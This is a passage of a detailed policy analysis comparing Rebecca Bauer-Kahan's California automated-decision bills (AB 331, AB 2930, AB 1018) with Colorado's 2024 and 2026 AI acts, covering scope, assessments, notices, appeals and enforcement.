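# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's automated decision bills and Colorado's AI Act compared

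## The five texts and the decisions they cover

An automated decision system is software that turns information about a person into a score, ranking, classification or recommendation that someone uses to make a decision about that person. Employers use these systems to screen job applicants, and landlords use them to screen tenants. Lenders, insurers, schools and hospitals use them too. Since 2023, legislators in several American states have tried to regulate them, mainly because they fear the software discriminates. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon in the California Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, has been one of the most persistent. She has carried three bills on the subject, none of which became law. Colorado passed a similar act in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026.

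The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018* (2025), a staff analysis of Bauer-Kahan's latest bill, collects many cases that support the fear. Amazon gave up on an automated hiring tool in 2015 after realising that it was screening out women. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. A system for finding high-risk patients rated Black patients as less at risk than equally sick white ones, because it predicted the cost of their care rather than their need for it. Because Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee, the analysis is best read as the case for her bill, though it quotes her opponents at length.

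In 2024 Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 2885, which put a definition of artificial intelligence into California law, and AB 1018 repeats that definition. Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools* quotes her on the first of her three bills: "I bring the gender lens to it."

| Text | Start | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| AB 331 | Introduced January 2023 | Stopped in an Assembly committee in 2023; formally dead 1 February 2024 |
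| AB 2930 | Introduced February 2024 | Passed the Assembly 21 May 2024; shelved in the Senate 31 August 2024 |
| 2024 Colorado act (SB 24-205) | Signed 17 May 2024 | Repealed and replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |
| AB 1018 | Introduced February 2025 | Passed the Assembly 50–16 on 2 June 2025; held over in September 2025; amended 21 and 28 August 2026; died with the session |
| 2026 Colorado act (SB 26-189) | Signed 14 May 2026 | Applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 |

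AB 331 never came to a floor vote. Two committees passed it, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee left it on the suspense file, where the committee holds costly bills until it decides which can advance. According to *Bill Texts* for AB 331, from the tracking service LegiScan, the bill formally ended on 1 February 2024, when it went back to the Chief Clerk under Joint Rule 56, which disposes of bills that have not left their first house in time.

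The Assembly passed AB 2930 on 21 May 2024, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2930*. That summer, amendments limited the bill to employment, as Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported. The last entry in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* for AB 2930 shows that it was moved to the Senate's inactive file on 31 August at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg. It was still there when the session ended.

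The third bill, AB 1018, came closest to becoming law. It passed the Assembly and two Senate committees, the latter by 11–2 and 5–2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). In the last hours of the 2025 session, Bauer-Kahan postponed it for a year to allow time for talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025). A much narrower version returned in August 2026, and on 30 August the Senate sent it to third reading, the stage at which senators vote. As of 1 December 2026, CalMatters' *AB 1018* page still listed that as the last action and showed no Senate floor vote. The session had ended by then, as Alajaji (2026) confirms in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, so the bill had died. Newsom did sign SB 947, a narrower bill on automated decisions in the workplace.

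Colorado moved much faster. SB 26-189 reached the Senate on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 14 May after it passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official history of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

### Who counts, and which fields

All five texts rely on the same few terms. A *consequential decision* affects a person's access to something important, such as a job, a flat, a loan or an operation, or the terms on which the person gets it. A *deployer*, such as an employer or a landlord, uses software to decide about people. A *developer* builds that software or substantially modifies it.

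The texts define developers and deployers differently. An employer that writes its own screening program is both under the California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023), since a developer may build "for its own use or for use by a third party". The same employer is only a deployer under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which exempts those who build software for internal purposes and do not offer it to anyone else. AB 331 and AB 1018 also name state and local agencies as possible developers and deployers, while Colorado's 2026 definitions cover "a person doing business in Colorado".

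The larger differences are in which fields the texts cover. The table leaves out AB 2930, which at first covered many fields but was later narrowed to employment. AB 1018 has two columns because its scope shrank so much.

| Field | AB 331 | 2024 Colorado act | AB 1018, April 2025 | AB 1018, August 2026 | 2026 Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Education | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
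| Housing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Financial services | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Health care | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Insurance | health only | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Government benefits or services | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Legal services | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Utilities | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Internet and telecommunications | yes | no | yes | no | no |
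| Family planning, adoption, child protection | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Criminal justice | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Voting or elections | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Places of public accommodation | no | no | yes | no | no |

AB 1018 covered fourteen fields in April 2025 and seven in its last version, whose text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026). The bill also dropped government penalties but kept government benefits. After these cuts, one exemption still refers to financial services as item seven on the list, although they are now fifth.

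Some of these removals weaken the bill's rationale. The best-known example in the committee's analysis is COMPAS, which scores defendants' likelihood of reoffending. ProPublica found in 2016 that in Broward County, Florida, it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. Another example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helped social workers choose families to investigate and disproportionately picked out poor ones. By August 2026 the list no longer included sentencing, bail or child protection, so AB 1018 would not have covered either kind of tool as such.

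The remaining decisions fall into seven fields in each state, under much the same headings, but Colorado's coverage is somewhat narrower than its headings suggest. In health care, hospitals, doctors and health plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are exempt from nearly all of the act except when they act as employers. They must still give patients a general notice, and they have further duties when software decides who gets financial help. Insurers that comply with an older Colorado statute on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Colorado covers housing only as the lease or purchase of a home, while AB 1018 also covered short-term lodging, appraisals and rental subsidies.

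Of the decision categories the texts share, employment varies most in scope. AB 331 covered self-employment and "automated task allocation", which would include much of how a delivery app treats its drivers. Colorado's 2026 act covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially influence access to the job or its pay. AB 1018's final version still counted hours, schedules, job tasks and productivity requirements as employment-related decisions.

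### How much the software must matter

Nearly all office decisions today involve some software, so each text needs a threshold for the software's role in a decision as well as a list of fields. The drafters worded these thresholds quite differently.

AB 331 applied to tools that make a consequential decision or are "a controlling factor" in making one. It did not define "controlling". It covered only tools "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to" do this, so it probably would not have applied to a recruiter who pasted résumés into a general-purpose chatbot.

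AB 2930 initially used the same phrase (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2930*, 2024) but later replaced it with "substantial factor", defined as an element of the process "capable of altering the outcome". Consumer Reports, which supported the bill, listed the new definition among the changes that strengthened it.

The 2024 Colorado act also used "substantial factor", which it defined as a factor that an AI system generates, that assists in making the decision, and that can alter the outcome. Any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer qualified if someone used it as a basis for the decision.

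For AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan dropped the "factor" test. The bill covered systems that "make or facilitate" a consequential decision, which the committee's staff thought more straightforward, but it did not define "facilitate". The last version covered a system only if the deployer used it, or its designer intended it, to *profile* someone. Profiling meant taking in a person's personal information and issuing a simplified output, such as a score, to evaluate the person or predict something about them.

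For Colorado's 2026 act to apply, the software must "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must also affect the outcome. The act's examples of such influence include ranking, scoring and recommending. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count. The attorney general may write rules clarifying "materially influence", with presumptions and worked examples.

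An employer with 400 applicants for one job might use a tool to score them all, then have a recruiter read the 20 applications with the highest scores.

The score alone determined the outcome for the other 380 applicants, because no person looked at them. That made it a controlling factor, so even AB 331, which has the strictest wording, ought to cover the tool if somebody built or adapted it for the purpose. The score could alter the outcome, which satisfies AB 2930 and the 2024 Colorado act. It evaluated each applicant from personal information and so facilitated the decision under AB 1018. It also shaped the result by ranking the applicants, as the 2026 Colorado act requires. All five texts therefore apply, despite their different thresholds.

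The texts give different results once the recruiter does more. Suppose she reads all 400 résumés, with the tool's score printed at the top of each. Under AB 331, the employer now has a good argument that the recruiter is in control. That argument fails under AB 2930 and the 2024 Colorado act, because a score she can see could change her mind, whether or not it did. AB 1018 very likely applies too, since the score is there to help her. The 2026 Colorado act applies only if she used the score as more than a trivial factor and it affected who got the job. The rejected applicant will rarely know whether that happened, and the recruiter may not be sure herself. The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" makes coverage depend on the recruiter's thinking rather than on the tool.

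The 2026 Colorado act is clearest about a tool that gives no score and only condenses each résumé into a paragraph. It excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. If the paragraph ends with "strong candidate", the exclusion no longer applies, because the tool has made a recommendation and is not solely summarising.

Under the other texts the answer is less certain. A summary would hardly be a controlling factor under AB 331. A summary that omits the applicant's one relevant qualification is certainly capable of altering the outcome, so the phrase in AB 2930 could cover it. The 2024 Colorado act reached "any content" used as a basis for the decision, though an employer could have tried to invoke its exception for narrow procedural tasks. Under AB 1018 the dispute would be over whether a paragraph of prose is a "simplified output" that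 evaluates the applicant. The bill's examples of such outputs (scores, classifications, recommendations) suggest it is not, but the list is open. Colorado's exclusion is more certain, but it leaves out summaries even though a bad one can hurt an applicant just as a bad score can.

A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained to the committee in April 2025 that AB 1018 regulated "even lower risk applications". It wanted several definitions clarified or narrowed, including that of "covered automated decision systems". The coalition did not single out the word "facilitate" in that definition, but its objection applies well there, because a tool that merely helps a person think facilitates the decision even if the person stays fully in charge. The coalition added that heavy duties would drive companies back to purely human decisions, where bias is harder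 to detect. The committee's staff conceded much of this, writing that the terms arguably included technologies that "play a relatively minor role in the decision-making process". They responded that one can argue for erring on the side of inclusion, and called for further talks.

The same analysis contains a better defence, though the staff did not use it for this purpose. In 2022 Toronto used software to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90 percent accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe. Officials had the final say and never overrode the tool. One city's beaches prove little about recruiters, but the case shows why a legislator would distrust a threshold that an employer can avoid by placing a person at the end of the process. The recruiter with 20 résumés on her desk is in a worse position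 than the Toronto officials because she never sees the score and so cannot override it.

On balance, the industry's complaint is strongest for summaries and similar aids, and weak for scoring tools. The profiling condition in the last version of AB 1018 partly addressed the complaint.

### Colorado's wording in AB 1018

That last version also contains passages that resemble the 2026 Colorado act. The clearest example is the definition of an *adverse outcome* as a decision that denies or reduces an opportunity or service, or offers it on materially worse terms. The term determines which applicants get an explanation and an appeal. It first appears in the official digests of AB 1018 in August 2026, three months after Colorado's governor signed the act.

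| Passage | 2026 Colorado act | AB 1018, 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcome: refusal | "denies, terminates, revokes, or materially reduces or restricts a consumer's access to" | "denies, terminates, revokes, or materially reduces or restricts a natural person's access to" |
| Adverse outcome: worse terms | "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, or effectively deny" | "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, or effectively deny" |
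| Adverse outcome: closing sentence | "the decision outcome materially influences price, cost sharing, compensation, or material terms" | "the decision outcome materially impacts price, cost sharing, compensation, or material terms" |
| Consequential decision | "decision, determination, or action made about a consumer that relates to" | "decision, determination, or action made about a natural person that relates to" |

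These passages are the same except that "consumer" has become "natural person" and "influences" has become "impacts". The closing sentence is the strongest sign of a connection between them, because it is odd and rather circular, and two drafters would be unlikely to write it independently.

The new opening of AB 1018's definition of a consequential decision fits badly with the list of fields that follows it. In 2025 the bill covered any decision that materially affected the "cost, terms, quality, or accessibility" of something on that list. In August 2026 the opening words of Colorado's definition replaced that phrase, but California's list remained. Read literally, the bill now dealt with a person's "selection for" an "employment-related decision", although people are not selected for decisions.

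A more serious problem is that AB 1018 no longer refers to cost and terms. Colorado's definition has a second part for decisions that change what a person pays, if the change is likely to restrict access, and AB 1018 has no equivalent. If a lender's software approves everybody but charges some borrowers so much that they cannot take the loan, that is an adverse outcome in both texts. In Colorado it is clearly also a consequential decision, while in California a lawyer would have had to argue that it "relates to" the provision of the loan. That argument might well have succeeded, but it would have been unnecessary under the 2025 wording.

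AB 1018 kept "make or facilitate" and did not adopt "materially influence", so the recruiter who reads all 400 scored résumés would still have fallen outside Colorado's rules more easily than California's.

The wording and dates suggest that California's drafters copied from Colorado. Both texts could instead come from a common draft, as lawmakers from several states had been working on such bills together. But Colorado's text came first, and the changes in AB 1018 look like adaptations to a bill that already referred to natural persons and material impacts.

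## Assessments, notices and appeals

A law on automated decisions can require someone to examine the software for discrimination, preferably before it harms anyone. It can also require the organisation using the software to tell people about a decision and give them some way to avoid or contest it. All three of Bauer-Kahan's bills began with both duties, as did Colorado's law in 2024. By the end of August 2026, only the second duty remained in either state's text.

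### Examining the software

The early texts targeted *algorithmic discrimination*, which occurs when the use of an automated system results in unlawful different treatment of a protected group or an unlawful unequal effect on it. Their main tool was the *impact assessment*, a written review of a system's purpose, its accuracy and whom it is likely to disadvantage.

| Text | Who assesses | When | Who can see the result |
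|---|---|---|---|
| AB 331 | Deployers and developers | By 1 January 2025, then yearly | Civil Rights Department, within 60 days of completion |
| AB 2930, employment version | Deployers and developers | Before first use or sale, then yearly | Civil Rights Department, within 30 days of a request; applicants get a summary |
| 2024 Colorado act | Deployers | On deployment, then yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Attorney general, within 90 days of a request |
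| AB 1018, September 2025 | Developers | Before first use or sale, then yearly | Attorney general, within 30 days of a request; deployers get a summary |
| 2026 Colorado act | Nobody | – | – |
| AB 1018, August 2026 | Nobody | – | – |

AB 331, the California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023), required assessments from both deployers and developers. A deployer had to analyse the tool's potential adverse impacts by sex, race, age, disability and several other characteristics, describe its safeguards, and explain how it had checked that the tool was valid. The developer had to write a similar document. Both also needed a governance programme with a named employee in charge. If that employee objected that a tool broke the law, the employer had to look into it. Deployers with fewer than 25 employees were exempt from these duties unless their tool affected more than 999 people a year.

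Under the employment-only text of AB 2930, if an assessment found "a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination", the deployer could not use the system, and the developer could not offer it, until someone had mitigated the risk. That text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)* (2024). None of the other texts in the table tied so strict a consequence to an assessment's findings, but the rule might have backfired. Any tool that learns from past hiring carries some risk, and a company that reported this in its own assessment would have lost the use of its software. The bill also let a deployer skip the assessment before first use if it ran an unmodified system as the developer intended and the developer had already assessed and documented it. In another version, on CalMatters, the assessments went on request to the California Privacy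 Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, rather than to the Civil Rights Department.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) imposed a general duty on developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the act's specific requirements had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove the opposite. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists eight such requirements for deployers, including assessments, notices and appeals.

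One of the eight was a risk-management programme, a standing process for finding, recording and reducing the risk of discrimination. The act measured the programme against published standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, and allowed for the company's size. Deployers also had to check each system for discrimination every year and tell the attorney general within 90 days of finding any. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff still owed reasonable care, but could skip the programme and the assessment if they used a system as intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any comparable assessment they had from the developer.

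Developers in Colorado had to give deployers the information they needed to write an assessment, including how the developers had evaluated the system and what they had done about possible bias, but did not have to write one themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared this division of duties to the one in privacy law between a company that decides how to use personal data and a company that processes the data on its behalf.

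In 2025, AB 1018 made the developer responsible instead. An older version of the bill, which CalMatters prints below the final text, required the developer to record the system's expected accuracy and reliability, any intended *disparate treatment* and any likely *disparate impact* for each use it had approved. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a tool that looks neutral affects a protected group differently.

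A hiring tool that rewards unbroken employment, for example, might score women lower because more of them have taken time off to raise children. Under AB 1018, the developer would have had to record when this was likely to happen, whether the approved use made it necessary, and whether it had considered alternatives. It would not have had to adopt one, which made the bill weaker than AB 2930 but gave the developer less reason to hide the problem. Companies would also have had a simpler question to answer, because AB 1018 required them to report any difference in effect. AB 2930 and the 2024 Colorado act required them to look for *unlawful* discrimination, which is a legal judgement.

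From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and the developer would have had to publish a short summary of the auditor's feedback. A developer that missed the deadline for an assessment or an audit could not have sold or deployed the system until it caught up.

Colorado's legislature repealed its assessment requirements in May 2026, along with the duty of reasonable care and the risk-management programme. Bauer-Kahan's August amendments removed the assessments and audits from California's AB 1018. The bill's last version still defines disparate impact and says the definition is for "internal compliance, risk assessment, and documentation required by this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires risk assessments.

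The 2026 Colorado act still requires developers to give deployers documentation covering the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations and risks, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. Developers must also announce material updates. AB 1018's final text required less documentation. Developers had to provide instructions for each approved use, a statement of whether the deployer could *fine-tune* the system (adjust it with additional data), and any technical information the deployer needed to comply. The text did not mention limitations or training data.

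Colorado's 2024 act covered risks that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", but the 2026 act covers only known ones. So a developer that has never tested its product for bias may truthfully say it has nothing to report.

### From the notice to the appeal

The duties towards individuals survived better. The case of one of the 380 applicants whom the employer turned down on the tool's score alone shows how much these duties help.

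A job applicant should get her first notice about the software before the decision. The 2024 Colorado act required the employer to tell her directly, if it could, and to describe the system and its purpose in plain language. The 2026 act accepts a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, if it explains how to find out more. The final AB 1018 also accepted a general notice on a website or an automatic reply.

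AB 331 and AB 2930 would have been more useful to her at this point. Because the decision rested solely on the software's output, she could have requested a different selection process, and the employer would have had to provide one if technically feasible. AB 1018 at first contained a broader right to opt out, but Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove it in July 2025 after business groups objected, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis.

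Colorado's 2024 act entitled the rejected applicant to the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision, including how far the system had contributed, but set no deadline for the explanation. The 2026 act sets a 30-day deadline but requires less detail. The employer must describe the decision and the software's role in it, explain her rights, and tell her how to request the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. An employer could probably comply by writing that software had scored every application and that only the top 20 had gone forward, without telling her why hers scored badly. Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on these explanations, and those rules may require more.

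The final AB 1018 had the same 30-day limit and the same short description, but a rejected job applicant could have requested much more information. The employer would have had 30 business days to tell her which of her characteristics the system had measured, whether a person had reviewed the result, and which "key parameters" had disproportionately affected it, such as a two-year gap in her career.

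The bill excused employers from giving the explanation when software sorted résumés "based on bona fide occupational qualifications". It did not define that phrase, which in employment law usually describes a narrow exception that lets an employer insist on a trait such as sex or religion because the job truly requires it. Under that meaning, the exemption would hardly ever apply. The drafters more likely meant ordinary requirements such as a degree or a licence, which would have exempted a good deal of automated résumé screening.

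Both states' 2026 texts let a job applicant correct factual mistakes in her data, for example if the tool misread the dates of her last job or confused her with somebody of the same name. Colorado's act does not require employers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Under AB 1018, if the correction would have changed the outcome, the employer had 30 days to fix the decision, if feasible. If that was not feasible, perhaps because somebody else already had the job, the employer had to explain why and let her request the deletion of her data.

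The appeal is the last step, and the two states differ most on it. The 2024 Colorado act required human review if technically feasible. The 2026 act provides for "meaningful human review", which means the reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, in this case the résumé, and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its score. These requirements address the problem seen in Toronto, where officials never overrode their beach software.

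But the employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 380 rejected applicants requested one, and each review took ten minutes, the reviewer would need about 63 hours. The employer will point out that it bought the tool to avoid this work. Until the attorney general's rules or a court ruling define what is reasonable, nobody can tell how much the right will help rejected applicants.

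AB 1018 had no such escape clause, and it set deadlines. The employer had to review a properly documented appeal within 30 business days, correct a wrong decision within another 30 days, and give reasons for a refusal. The final text did not say that a human had to review the appeal, so read literally, it would have let an employer run the application through the software again. It also required only deployers with more than 25 employees to offer correction and appeal, a threshold that Colorado does not have.

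AB 1018 also had a timing problem. Colorado employers must explain the right to correction and review in the letter they send after a rejection. The last version of AB 1018 moved that explanation to the information an applicant received only on request. The employer could take 30 days to send the first letter and 30 business days to answer her request, about ten weeks in all. She had 30 business days, or about six weeks, to correct or appeal. It was unclear when that period began, but if it began with the decision, it could have ended before she learned of her right to correct or appeal. This looks like an accident of late redrafting.

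Financial industry groups, including the California Credit Union League, objected to appeals of any kind. They told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an appeal would force lenders back to manual underwriting of a kind that mortgage lenders have not regularly used for nearly three decades. Bauer-Kahan exempted financial companies from the duties of developers, but they still had to offer appeals as deployers. Colorado's "commercially reasonable" standard addresses their objection better but protects borrowers less.

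Both states let companies withhold trade secrets from these disclosures if they tell the person they have done so. Colorado's deployers must keep their records for at least three years after a decision, while AB 1018 required them to keep records for as long as they used the system, plus five years.

### What an individual cannot see

Suppose that half of the 400 applicants were women, and that the 20 who went forward were 15 men and 5 women. Men then succeeded three times as often as women. Each of the 195 rejected women can receive an accurate letter, check her data, find no mistakes and lose her appeal because her score was below the cut-off. None of them can see the gap, because it appears only in the overall results, which the employer and the developer hold. The gap would not prove discrimination, since the men may have been better qualified, but nobody can ask what caused it until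 someone compares the results for men and women.

The main argument for assessments, and a strong one, is that they can reveal bias by examining many decisions together. The cases that started the debate involved this kind of bias. Amazon's engineers found the bias in their hiring tool by looking at how it rated many candidates. The bill's sponsors, the advocacy group TechEquity Action and the service workers' union SEIU California, cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white ones with the same financial profile. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, they called for tools to be tested before anyone used them on the public, and for an independent third party to verify the tests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also supported the bill.

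The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the auditors and wanted self-assessments instead. It argued that the few existing auditing firms would have a near-monopoly, charge inflated fees, and gain access to sensitive proprietary information without any standards of care or liability.

The committee's staff replied that audits stop companies from competing by skimping on safety and create a record of whether a company took reasonable care. They said state agencies lack the money and expertise to do the audits themselves. The staff also quoted a 2024 federal report that called independent audits central to accountability. The same report said that standards for auditors still needed much work, which lends some support to the Chamber's position. Bauer-Kahan made large concessions to the coalition. She postponed the developers' audits to 2030 so that an auditing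 market could form, limited evaluations to one a year, and dropped audits of deployers.

The coalition's case was weaker on trade secrets. The 2025 bill let developers redact trade secrets from what they gave deployers and auditors. The attorney general could demand an unredacted assessment, but the public could not obtain it through a records request, and handing it over did not waive trade-secret protection.

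Public bodies gave the largest cost estimates. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterwards. The combined cost to counties might have been hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The courts feared losing their pretrial risk tools, because the universities, nonprofits and other states that build them had little financial reason to comply with a California law.

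These are the agencies' own estimates, and they are of little use for estimating the cost of assessments. The university's figure combines audits with administration, training and system changes. California's health and human services departments said their costs would depend on the number of systems and the complexity of the appeals process, and appeals stayed in the bill. The State Water Board worried about Excel workbooks, but the final version excludes spreadsheets by name. The courts' objection was more serious, but it went away when Bauer-Kahan took criminal justice out of the bill.

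The final AB 1018 kept the notices and appeals and dropped the assessments, which is odd given what business groups had said a year earlier. In July 2025 the Chamber's coalition demanded the deletion of every notice, opt-out and appeal, calling them "wholly unrelated to and unnecessary for" a bill meant to reduce bias through assessments. The coalition was bargaining and opposed the whole bill, but it had a point that assessment is the duty that finds bias. A yearly self-assessment that the attorney general could inspect would have met most of the coalition's stated objections and preserved the one document likely to reveal the gap between the men and the women.

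### What binds in California

AB 1018 died, so Californians have to rely on other rules. The state's consumer privacy act calls for regulations that let people opt out of businesses' use of automated decision-making technology and find out how it works. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a business that answers a request for this information must give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely outcome for that person. The California Privacy Protection Agency has adopted rules on the subject, which AB 1018 would have left in force. After July 2025, the bill offered no opt-out beyond the one in those rules.

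They fill only part of the gap. The privacy act binds businesses but not state and local agencies, which AB 1018 also covered, so the act does not help someone applying for a county job. For applicants to private employers, much depends on the exceptions to the opt-out.

SB 947, the workplace bill Newsom signed in September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal. It therefore protects existing workers but not job applicants whom software rejects.

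## Who enforces the rules, and what a violation costs

Of the five texts, only AB 331 would have let a rejected applicant sue an employer for breaking the bill's rules. The others left enforcement to public officials, and by the end of August 2026 both states' texts allowed only the attorney general to enforce them.

| Text | Who could sue | Largest fixed penalty | Warning before a suit |
|---|---|---|---|
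| AB 331, April 2023 | Individuals, for discrimination; attorney general and local public lawyers, for any violation | $10,000 per day for an assessment not handed in | 45 days, only if a public lawyer wanted an injunction |
| AB 2930, February 2024 | Attorney general and local public lawyers | $25,000 per violation involving discrimination; $10,000 per day for a withheld assessment | 45 days, only before an injunction |
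| AB 2930, August 2024 | Civil Rights Department | $25,000 per violation involving discrimination | 45 days, only before an injunction |
| 2024 Colorado act | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation (as reported) | None |
| AB 1018, before 28 August 2026 | Attorney general, local public lawyers, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner | $25,000 per violation | None |
| AB 1018, 28 August 2026 | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation | 60 days, until 2030 |
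| 2026 Colorado act | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation (as reported) | 60 days, until 2030 |

Both Colorado acts treat a violation as a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act. The reported maximum penalty of $20,000 comes from that law, because neither of the two acts states a dollar amount.

### How the private suit disappeared

Until April 2023, AB 331 would have allowed "a person" to sue over any violation and claim damages. The bill's narrower last text, the California Legislature's *AB 331* (2023), would have let an individual sue a deployer for algorithmic discrimination from 2026, but required her to prove that the tool's use had caused her actual harm. A successful plaintiff could have recovered damages and her lawyer's fees. The official digest also lists developers as possible defendants, but the operative clause names only deployers.

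Other violations, such as a missing notice, were left to the attorney general and to district, county and city lawyers, who could obtain court orders and legal fees but not civil penalties. The Civil Rights Department could fine a company for failing to submit an assessment, and each day the company used the tool without filing counted as a separate violation. An employer that did so for 100 days could have owed $1 million.

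After AB 331 stalled, Capitol Weekly wrote that Bauer-Kahan would very likely reconsider private suits and give companies more chance to correct their mistakes. AB 2930, which she brought to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in 2024, dropped private suits and relied on public lawyers. It added a $25,000 penalty, but only for violations involving discrimination. An employer that failed only to give the required notices risked a court order and having to pay the other side's legal fees. The bill's last text made the Civil Rights Department the only enforcer and removed the earlier daily fines.

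Companies' chance to correct violations barely grew from one bill to the next. Under both, a company could avoid an injunction by fixing a violation within 45 days and confirming the fix under penalty of perjury. Under AB 2930, it could still face the $25,000 penalty, because that claim required no warning and fixing the violation did not end it.

### Defences and cure periods in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it and did not require a warning first. It protected careful companies in other ways, including a presumption that they had used reasonable care if they met the act's requirements and any rules the attorney general added.

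A company that broke the act could escape liability if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to follow a recognised risk-management framework and prove that it had met all these conditions. An employer therefore had a possible defence if its own review showed that its tool marked down women and it then corrected the tool, but not if it learned of the problem from the attorney general. This was a sensible incentive for companies to check their own systems, since such bias is hard to see from outside.

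The 2026 act has a *cure period* instead. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must notify the company and give it 60 days to fix it before suing. Companies that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly lose this protection. A company therefore gains less by looking for its own mistakes, but this matters less than it would have in 2024 because most of the remaining duties concern notices and documents.

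The cure period ends on 1 January 2030. From January 2028 the attorney general must report to legislators each year how many suits he has filed and how many cure periods companies have missed. This reporting requirement is in the same subsection and expires with it, so the act guarantees only two reports.

### The bargaining of August 2026

Amendments to AB 1018 before those of 28 August had already removed auditors from the list of possible defendants. The Orange County Business Council acknowledged this and other concessions on 24 August. Its *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) explains that the group still opposed the bill, partly because the prospect of civil liability could discourage small and midsize businesses from adopting new technology.

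The California Chamber of Commerce led a broader appeal to senators, posted on the website of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA's *Floor Alert* objects that the amendments did not make the attorney general the sole enforcer or include a 60-day right to cure, "in direct contrast to Colorado's" model. It also calls Colorado's experience "a warning, not a roadmap" and the 2026 act an "untested regulatory experiment". The coalition wanted Colorado's limits on enforcement without the duties that Colorado enforces. That position is consistent for an opponent, but it makes the alert a poor guide to whether Colorado's law is good.

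The coalition almost certainly wrote its undated alert before it had seen the last amendments, made on 28 August, because its complaint about enforcement would have been false after them. The text on CalMatters shows that Bauer-Kahan removed every enforcer except the attorney general and added a 60-day cure period, a provision that would expire on 1 January 2030. The coalition did not get everything it wanted, as the bill still required notices, corrections and appeals, and did not stop cities and counties from passing their own rules. AB 331 had banned some local rules, those on assessments and governance programmes.

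California's cure clause was stricter than Colorado's in one respect, because a company lost the cure period after a single earlier notice of violation, even if it had fixed the problem. But the clause refers to a *developer* that has received such a notice, so an employer could have argued that it did not apply to deployers.

The Senate never voted on the amended bill, so it is unknown whether the concessions won over any senators.

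### The price of 1,000 missing notices

An employer might use a scoring tool to reject 1,000 people and send none of them the explanation that both 2026 texts require. If each missing letter is one violation, the maximum penalty is $25 million under AB 1018 and $20 million in Colorado. If the whole failure is one violation, the maximums are $25,000 and $20,000. Neither AB 1018 nor the 2026 Colorado act defines what counts as a single violation, and how violations are counted affects the total far more than the $5,000 difference in the maximum per violation.

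For these letters, counting a violation for each person is the more natural reading, because the employer owes each of them a separate explanation. But both states accept a general notice before the decision, so an employer that forgot to put one on its website has arguably committed only one violation, no matter how many people applied. A Colorado court would have to look to the Consumer Protection Act to decide how to count violations.

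An employer would rarely pay the maximum. AB 1018 let the court consider how serious and wilful the violation was, what the company could afford, and whether it had tried to fix the problem. In either state, a first-time offender that had not acted knowingly could probably send the 1,000 letters within 60 days and pay nothing. Failure to send a notice due before the decision is harder to cure, because the employer has already made the decision.

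### Ordinary discrimination suits

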